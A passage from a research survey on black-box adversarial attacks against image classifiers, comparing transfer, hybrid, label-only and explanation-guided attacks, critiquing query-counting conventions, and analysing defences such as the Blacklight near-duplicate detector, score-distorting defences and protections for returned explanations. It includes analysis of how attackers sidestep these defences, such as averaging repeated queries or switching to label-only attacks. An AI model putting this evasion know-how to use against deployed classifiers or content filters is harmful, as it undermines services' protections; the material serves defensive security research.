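The transfer success rates in the first row can mislead without a baseline. Suya and colleagues report that Square Attack's random starting pattern fools Inception-v3 about 35% of the time, while I-FGSM, using ten gradient steps on a surrogate, managed 17.7% at what appears to be the same bound. The images differ, but the I-FGSM figure is inflated by some errors that the network makes without an attack. Transfer experiments therefore need random noise of the same size as a control. OPS succeeds far more often than Square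 Attack's random starting pattern.

At about 100 queries, the hybrid and label-only columns can't be compared directly, even though they look equal, because their targets and bounds differ. In the SQBA experiment, the best of four earlier label-only attacks succeeded only 11.4% of the time on VGG-16, so the surrogate made a large difference there. BASES is stronger still, succeeding in 95.9% to 99.7% of targeted attacks within 50 queries, though its surrogates included models closely related to every target. A hybrid attack is therefore the best choice at this budget if a good surrogate is available. DPAttack, which needs no surrogate, fools about two thirds of the images.

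At an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, search without a surrogate succeeds so often by 1,000 queries that there is little room for improvement. The attack using returned gradients looks worse than DPAttack in this row, but its ℓ2 limit of 1.25 is less than a fifteenth of the ℓ2 distance that DPAttack's bound allows. Unguided search under the same ℓ2 limit succeeded on only 6.7% of images. Returned gradients therefore help most when the bound is tight and unguided search usually fails.

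SPARC needed 72 queries on average, but the explanation-guided cell at 100 queries is empty because that average guarantees only a 27% success rate at this budget, and because SPARC's ℓ2 limit of 20 is 16 times the limit for the returned gradient.

### Why figures from different papers don't line up

Differences in perturbation bounds distort comparisons between attacks the most. In *BlackboxBench*, Square Attack's success rate against the same target rises from 31% to 100% as the ℓ∞ bound increases from 1/255 to 32/255.

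Reported success rates can differ widely even for the same attack, architecture and query budget. Krone and colleagues report 80.4% for SimBA against the transformer ViT-B/16 at 10,000 queries, while *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) reports 46%. Different bounds or settings for SimBA may explain the gap, which is larger than most of the improvements claimed for new attacks.

Averages over successful runs reward attacks that fail on hard images. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that covers a small part of the image, instead counts every failure at the full query limit. For the ten runs from the start of this report, the two conventions give:

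| Limit | Mean over successes | Mean with failures at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 314 | 520 |
| 10,000 | 775 | 2,620 |

The second mean has a simple interpretation. With S(b) for the success rate at budget b and B for the limit, it equals

Σ [1 − S(b)] for b from 0 to B − 1,

the area above the success curve. It ranks attacks fairly only if they have the same limit. For SimBA and Square Attack on Inception-v3, the successful runs alone suggest that SimBA needs 7 times as many queries (1,567 against 221). Counting failures at 10,000 makes it 11 times (2,849 against 260). *STROKE* counts rounds of evaluating candidates, so a reader must also check how many queries a round takes.

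Preparing an attack can take many more queries than running it, and these are easily overlooked. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) trains a surrogate on the target's answers to generated images. Raising the training queries from 10,000 to 200,000 lifted transfer success on CIFAR-10 from 68.8% to 99.3%. For an attacker with 1,000 photographs, the extra 190,000 queries would yield about 305 more successes, or about 620 queries for each. Square Attack needed a mean of 147 queries on a CIFAR-10 network in Krone and colleagues' tests. Directly attacking the images on which transfer failed might therefore take fewer queries, unless those images are unusually hard.

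Weak baselines are a problem even when the counting is sound. *Opportunistic Target Selection* makes an untargeted attack commit early to one wrong class, a small change that raised success on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70% for SimBA and from 81% to 94% for Square Attack. An attack that beats the original SimBA by 20 points might not beat this version. But updating the baseline doesn't always overturn a claim. Suya and colleagues compared a label-only attack based on Bayesian optimisation with RayS, a baseline missing from the attack's original paper, and the Bayesian attack kept its lead at small budgets. It lost to Square Attack when scores were available.

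Training surrogates on the target's own data is the hardest fault to correct for afterwards, because nobody can calculate from the published figures how the attack would perform without that advantage. In the experiments by Jalwana and colleagues, it added 4 to 14 points.

Transfer attacks also have a budget of computing time. Suya and colleagues found that the success rate of one targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from below 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough. It did slightly worse than another attack after 100 steps, but each of its steps took about half as long, so it did better when both had the same time. In *BlackboxBench*, however, untargeted attacks with momentum did best at ten steps and got worse with more. Giving every attack the same number of steps may therefore stop some too early and others too late.

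### One claim from each approach

Krone and colleagues claim that on ViT-B/16, their optimisation-based attack, RIBA, needs 22.5% fewer queries at the median than earlier attacks. They tested all the attacks on the same images with the same perturbation bound and counted RIBA's five random starting queries, but the main attacks they compared it with date from 2019 and 2020.

OPS is a pure transfer attack, so it reached its 98.7% success rate without querying the target. Unlike the rates in RobustBlack, however, this figure includes images the target already misclassified, and the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target.

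BASES, a hybrid attack, counts its queries properly, but its surrogates are so similar to its targets that its success rates are close to a best case.

Among explanation-guided attacks, MEAttack is compared against an old baseline, and its query count is unclear. PriSM's query saving is measured against attacks that don't use a surrogate. XSub's query count doesn't include choosing the donor images.

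### A fair test of all three

None of these studies tests all three approaches under one protocol. *BlackboxBench* covers optimisation, transfer and hybrid attacks, but on two sets of images, and it does not include attacks that use explanations returned by the target model. Two of its transfer attacks, FIA and NAA, use attributions, but compute them from the surrogate model. Quan and colleagues compared attacks guided by returned explanations with an unguided search and a surrogate-based attack, but not with pure transfer.

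A fair test could run every attack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images, all correctly classified by the target, at the same ℓ∞ bound, say 0.05. A second run at a much tighter bound, such as 4/255, would show whether explanations help more when ordinary search has difficulty. The test should separate targets that return scores from those that return only labels. In each condition, the target would return no explanation, an unsigned map or a full gradient. The surrogates should differ from the target in architecture and training images, and a second set trained on the target's own data would show how much sharing that data helps the attacker.

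*GRAPE* (2026), a method for optimising functions of many variables that uses adversarial attacks as a test case, offers a good counting rule. Every input that the classifier evaluates is one query, a run ends at the first input with a negative margin, and a failure counts as the full budget. The fair test would add all preparation queries. With 1,000 queries per image, the attacks would then divide their budgets as follows:

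| Attack | Preparation | Left for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided search | 0 | 1,000 |
| Transfer or hybrid, ready-made surrogate | 0 | 1,000 |
| Hybrid, surrogate trained on 20,000 answers and used for 1,000 images | 20 | 980 |
| Search guided by one returned explanation | 1 | 999 |
| Search guided by a map of 20 patches | 21 | 979 |
| Search guided by LIME at its default setting | 1,000 | 0 |

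Pure transfer would use only one of its 1,000 queries, to submit the finished image. A hybrid attack would still have 999 queries left if its transferred example failed. The results should also show how many queries it takes to attack a single image, including preparation. The trained surrogate is not an option in that case because preparing it takes 20,000 queries.

Every explanation-guided attack should be compared with a copy that follows a random explanation but is otherwise identical, including in its number of queries. If the explanation is a map of important regions, the random regions should have the same size and shape, because changing neighbouring pixels together helps by itself. If it is a gradient, one control would keep the magnitudes and randomise the signs, and another would use the gradient from a different photograph of the same class. If guided search beats unguided search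 but not its random copy, the gain comes from how the attack groups or restricts its changes rather than from the explanation.

The main result should be the success rate over all 1,000 images at 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Using the same images for every attack makes small differences easier to detect. If two attacks have different outcomes on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is at most √(0.10/1,000), or one percentage point. With a separate set of 1,000 images for each attack and success rates near 50%, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

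## How do defences change the effective query budget?

Attack papers usually assume that the service answers every query truthfully. A provider can instead refuse inputs that look like part of an attack, distort the scores it returns, or ban customers who submit forbidden content. The attacker's effective query budget is then the number of useful answers it receives, which can be far smaller than the number of queries it sends.

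### Detectors that remember past queries

Blacklight, the detector by Li and colleagues that looks for near-copies, stores a short fingerprint of every query and compares new queries with it:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the rounded values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
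3. Convert each run into a number with a one-way hash function, whose output looks random and can't be traced back to the pixels. A secret value in the calculation stops outsiders from computing the same numbers.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 of them with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one value in a CIFAR-10 image alters at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average fewer than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint changes. Unrelated photographs share almost none of these numbers. A million fingerprints take up about 2 GB, and the service can clear them every day or two.

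Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries each. These are the ImageNet results, from 50 images per attack:

| Attack | Median queries to succeed, no defence | Mean queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| NES, labels | most runs failed | 6 | 95.2% |
| ECO (scores, no gradient estimate) | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
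| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |

Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. When the service also rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded at all.

The share of queries flagged matters more than the speed of detection, because a banned attacker can continue from another account. Stateful Detection, an earlier detector, detected attacks on CIFAR-10 after about 50 queries but then cleared its memory, so it flagged fewer than 2% of all attack queries. Attackers who continued succeeded on 78% to 100% of images.

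If a service rejects 98.3% of queries, a budget of 1,000 yields 17 answers, but the real loss may be greater than that count suggests. On CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack never succeeded against Blacklight, although Blacklight flagged only 68.8% of its queries. At that rate, 100,000 queries would yield about 31,000 answers, 15 times the median number the attack needs without a defence. The rejected queries are probably the ones the attack most needs, since the small steps that refine an adversarial example produce the queries most similar to earlier ones.

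The false-alarm rate was below 0.1% on the test images. At that rate, a service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would reject fewer than 1,000 of them. Lowering the threshold from 25 shared numbers to 15 catches more attacks that use large perturbations, but it raised the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.74%, or 7,400 rejections a day for the same service. Real traffic could produce many more false alarms because customers upload video frames and several shots of the same scene, while the test collections consist mostly of distinct pictures. A busy service also compares each query with far more fingerprints than it would get from the 10,000 to 50,000 images in those collections.

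Attacks that use very few queries are harder to detect. Li and colleagues simulated such attacks by keeping only an evenly spaced sample of each attack's queries. When 50 queries remained, Blacklight detected 89% of Boundary Attack's runs and every run of the other attacks. With ten, it detected between 31% and 100% of runs, depending on the attack. This is only indirect evidence about recent attacks such as DPAttack, which choose their queries differently.

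Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) point out in *How stealthy is stealthy?* that adaptive attacks have since beaten several detectors of this type. Newer detectors are claimed to do better. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2025) describes its detector as efficient and robust, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes to recognise attacks in progress from the changes between successive queries. Given the record of earlier detectors, other teams need to test these claims.

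### One transferred input leaves no pattern

Blacklight needs at least two similar inputs to detect an attack, and a pure transfer attack sends only one. Unless someone has recently submitted the original photograph, the stored history contains no similar image, so the detector leaves the success rate of transfer attacks unchanged.

If a detector blocked every query after the first, a hybrid attack would have only its initial transfer attempt. In the targeted ImageNet test of *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, success with AutoZOOM would fall from 98.0% to 3.4%. BASES would lose much less against VGG-19, falling from 96% to 54%, because its large set of surrogates already transfers well.

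Blacklight detects attackers who train their own surrogate only if their training queries resemble one another. Ordinary photographs don't resemble one another, but searching for pairs of images on either side of the decision boundary produces near-copies. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training to defend against transfer attacks as well.

An attacker who receives gradients needs few queries, but more than one. Li and colleagues simulated attackers with perfect gradient estimates. The Blacklight detector caught all of the attacks averaging 6.33 queries and 81% of those averaging 3.13. A detector can therefore help even when the service returns so much information that a limit of 1,000 queries would barely constrain the attacker.

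### Scores that mislead the attacker

Other defences answer every query but change the scores. The three 2026 defences described here keep the predicted label, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, multiply the network's raw scores by a new random factor m for each query, before the network converts them to probabilities. The ratio between any two class probabilities is then raised to the power m. Take the cat photograph whose margin falls from 0.50 to 0.17 after a useful perturbation:

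| Image | True margin | Returned with m = 0.5 | Returned with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Perturbed | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

If the service draws 0.5 for the original and 3 for the perturbed image, the attacker sees the margin rise from 0.24 to 0.50 and discards a good step.

The dashed-line defence by Fu and colleagues always gives the same answer for the same image. It divides the range of possible margins into intervals of length τ. For a margin L in an interval that starts at b, it returns one of two values:

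- upper: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)
- lower: b + hτ − h(L − b)

The upper value falls as the true margin falls, while the lower value rises. Each interval consists of narrow strips that alternate between the two. With the settings from the experiments, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, an attack could go like this (the margins are differences between raw scores, so they can exceed 1):

| True margin | Value used | Returned margin |
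|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | upper | 4.88 |
| 4.0 | lower | 0.60 |
| 2.8 | lower | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | upper | 3.20 |

The attacker accepts the second image and then gets stuck, because both of the better images that follow appear worse. Reversing the search doesn't reliably help, since a higher returned margin can mean that the image got better or worse. If the returned value were chosen at random from the two, an attacker could uncover both by repeating the query, which is why Fu and colleagues prefer fixed strips.

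*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to control the gradient an attacker infers from the scores. For each query, the server computes how the raw scores depend on every pixel. It then searches for a slightly different set of probabilities whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. Unlike the other two defences, this one needs access to the network's internals.

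All three teams tested their defence with untargeted Square Attack on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05:

| Defence | Target | Query budget | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 100% | 48.5% |
| Dashed line | WideResNet-50 | 2,500 | 98.4% | 27.7% |
| Gradient confusion | ViT-B/16 | 1,000 | 97.9% | 33.8% |

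These results can't be ranked because their targets and budgets differ. In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 queries, Javeri and colleagues measured 30.7% for gradient confusion and 47.3% for random scaling with factors up to 10.

The successful runs against random scaling took only 14 queries on average. Many images were therefore probably misclassified after Square Attack's starting pattern or first few squares, before the false scores could disrupt the search much.

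### What honest users lose

A customer who uses the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a human, needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network, random scaling raised this error from 0.027 to 0.040 with factors up to 10, and to 0.045 with factors up to 1,000.

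The last figure is low only because the network is rarely wrong. It misclassifies 4.5% of images, so its calibration error would be 0.045 if the service reported near-certainty every time. Random scaling with a typical factor of about 500 does almost exactly that, leaving the customer with little more than a label. Under the same treatment, an ImageNet classifier that is right 78% of the time would have a calibration error of about 0.22.

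Fu and colleagues limit the change in the margin to τ but report no calibration error. A shift of several units in raw scores is large. With two classes, for example, returning a margin of 0.60 instead of the true 4.0 lowers the confidence from 98% to 65%. The changes in probability, summed over all classes, averaged 0.58 for gradient confusion and 0.33 for random scaling. The 0.58 exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, perhaps because gradient confusion rescales the probabilities and corrects the top label after applying the limit. Gradient confusion also adds about 15% to the computing time.

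### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker can reduce the effect of random scaling by averaging several answers to the same query. Dashtbani and colleagues found that, with scaling factors up to 10, averaging ten answers per step raised Square Attack's success on CIFAR-10 from 40.5% to 55.5%. Each step then takes ten queries, so a budget of 10,000 covers only 1,000 steps. Blacklight can also easily detect ten identical queries in a row, so it would complement random scaling.

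Averaging repeated queries does not help when the defence always gives the same answer to the same input. Fu and colleagues instead tried several changes to Square Attack's rule for accepting a candidate. The best change raised success against the dashed-line defence from 27.7% to 39.1%. However, this version succeeded on only 41.9% of images when there was no defence, so a stronger adaptive attack may well exist.

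The adaptive test of gradient confusion is weaker still. Javeri and colleagues report a worst-case attack success rate of 30.1% on ViT-B/16, below the 33.8% that ordinary Square Attack achieved. Their explanation of why the defence works also seems incomplete. On CIFAR-10, the apparent gradient deviated from the true one by about 25° to 28° on average. If the margin were linear, a 28° deviation would require only 28% more queries for the same accuracy, far too small an increase to explain a fall in attack success from 99.4% to 30.7%. Sudden jumps in the returned scores between similar images may matter more than the angle.

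All three defences preserve the predicted label, so an attack that uses only labels receives the same answers as before and needs just as many queries. Dashtbani et al. and Fu et al. both acknowledge this limit. Dashtbani et al. add that label-only attacks need far more queries, but that is no longer a strong argument for these defences. Random scaling may stop Square Attack on half the ResNet-50 images, but an attacker who switches to ADBA-md can still fool nearly all of them at the same bound, usually within a few hundred queries.

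Altering scores therefore cannot make an untargeted attack need more queries than a label-only attack does. It could achieve more against targeted attacks, where label-only methods still need many more queries. Adding random noise to the input can also disturb label-only attacks, because the noise sometimes changes the label near the decision boundary. But it changes labels for honest users too, and in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points.

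### When only flagged queries are expensive

Some classifiers block content such as malware or forbidden images. Submitting a harmless input to such a filter has no consequences, but a flagged input may get the attacker's account banned. Debenedetti and colleagues argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that counting all queries equally is therefore misleading. If each flagged input brings a ban, the relevant measure is the number of flagged queries.

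The eight-feature example in RayS shows the difference. If the original input is forbidden, every query that keeps the correct label is flagged and every query that changes it passes.

| Stage of the attack | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the first boundary | 10 | 4 |
| Flipping halves | 10 | 5 |
| Flipping pairs | 4 | 4 |
| Flipping single features | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 37 | 22 |

The attack uses 22 queries if only flagged ones count, compared with 37 in total. About half of the binary search queries pass the filter, but it flags every failed flip. Most flips fail once the direction is good, so the later stages use the most flagged queries.

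An attack that starts from the forbidden image and stops at its first success does worse when only flagged queries count, because the filter flags every query except the last. Square Attack's mean of 221 queries on Inception-v3 would include 220 flagged ones. A transfer attempt has at most one flagged query, and none if it succeeds. Counting only flagged queries therefore favours transfer even more than counting all queries, and it can change how optimisation attacks rank. Even ten flagged queries may be too many if a service bans an account at the first violation.

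A filter and a near-duplicate detector such as Blacklight reject different queries. Blacklight can reject a query that the filter would have passed, so an attacker facing both has to keep the number of queries rejected by each one low.

### Protecting returned explanations

Because a raw gradient helps an attacker so much, a provider may prefer to return less detail. Rounding every gradient value to its sign removes much of the detail but leaves all that an attacker needs for a step under an ℓ∞ bound. Removing the signs and keeping the sizes is far more effective. In the experiment by Quan and colleagues, this eliminated most of the attacker's gain at 1,000 queries, but less of it at 8,000.

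With an unsigned explanation, the user can't tell whether each feature raised or lowered the model's score. A rejected loan applicant would learn that the number of open accounts mattered, but not whether to open or close some. An unsigned map may be enough for a doctor checking that a classifier used the right part of a scan.

Returning only the most influential features protects less than it seems to. If the gradient's values follow a bell curve, the largest 1% by size account for 8.5% of its squared length. A direction built from only those values, with their signs, has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the full gradient. On a 224 by 224 colour image, an attacker would need about 25,000 score queries to estimate an equally accurate direction. The restriction works better under an ℓ∞ bound, where changing only the returned features achieves less than 4% of the largest possible fall in the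 margin.

Adding noise has a similar weakness, because it ruins the explanation for the user long before it becomes useless to the attacker. Suppose the service returns the gradient plus random noise ten times as long. The cosine with the true gradient falls to 0.10, which still saves the attacker about 3,000 queries, but a user who reads the sign of a single pixel's value will be right only 53% of the time. The attacker can use a slight correlation across all 150,528 values, while the user needs each value to be reliable. Adding fresh noise to each request weakens the defence further, because averaging 100 answers for the same image would restore the cosine to 0.71. The service should at least return the same noise for the same image.

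XRand (2022) adds randomness in a more controlled way. It hides which features are most important using local differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a returned answer can reveal about the true one. It mainly addresses attackers who use explanations to plant hidden triggers in malware classifiers, so its results don't directly measure protection against adversarial examples.

Such privacy can make explanations less accurate. In a simple form of the idea, suppose 10 of 100 features are important and the service reports each feature's status correctly with 73% probability. The user then sees about 7 important features mixed with about 24 unimportant ones. XRand aims to keep its explanations more faithful than this, but any limit on what an attacker can learn about the top features also limits what an honest user can learn about them.

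A provider can also limit how often it returns explanations, rather than what they contain. An applicant usually needs one explanation of one decision, while a gradient attack works best with a new gradient at every step. In the transfer benchmark, ten steps on ResNet-50's own gradient fooled the network about twice as often as one step. Allowing one explanation per image and refusing explanations for near-copies would keep the attacker's success rate closer to the one-step rate. Honest users could no longer vary an input slightly to see how the explanation changes, and developers often check whether an explanation can be trusted this way.
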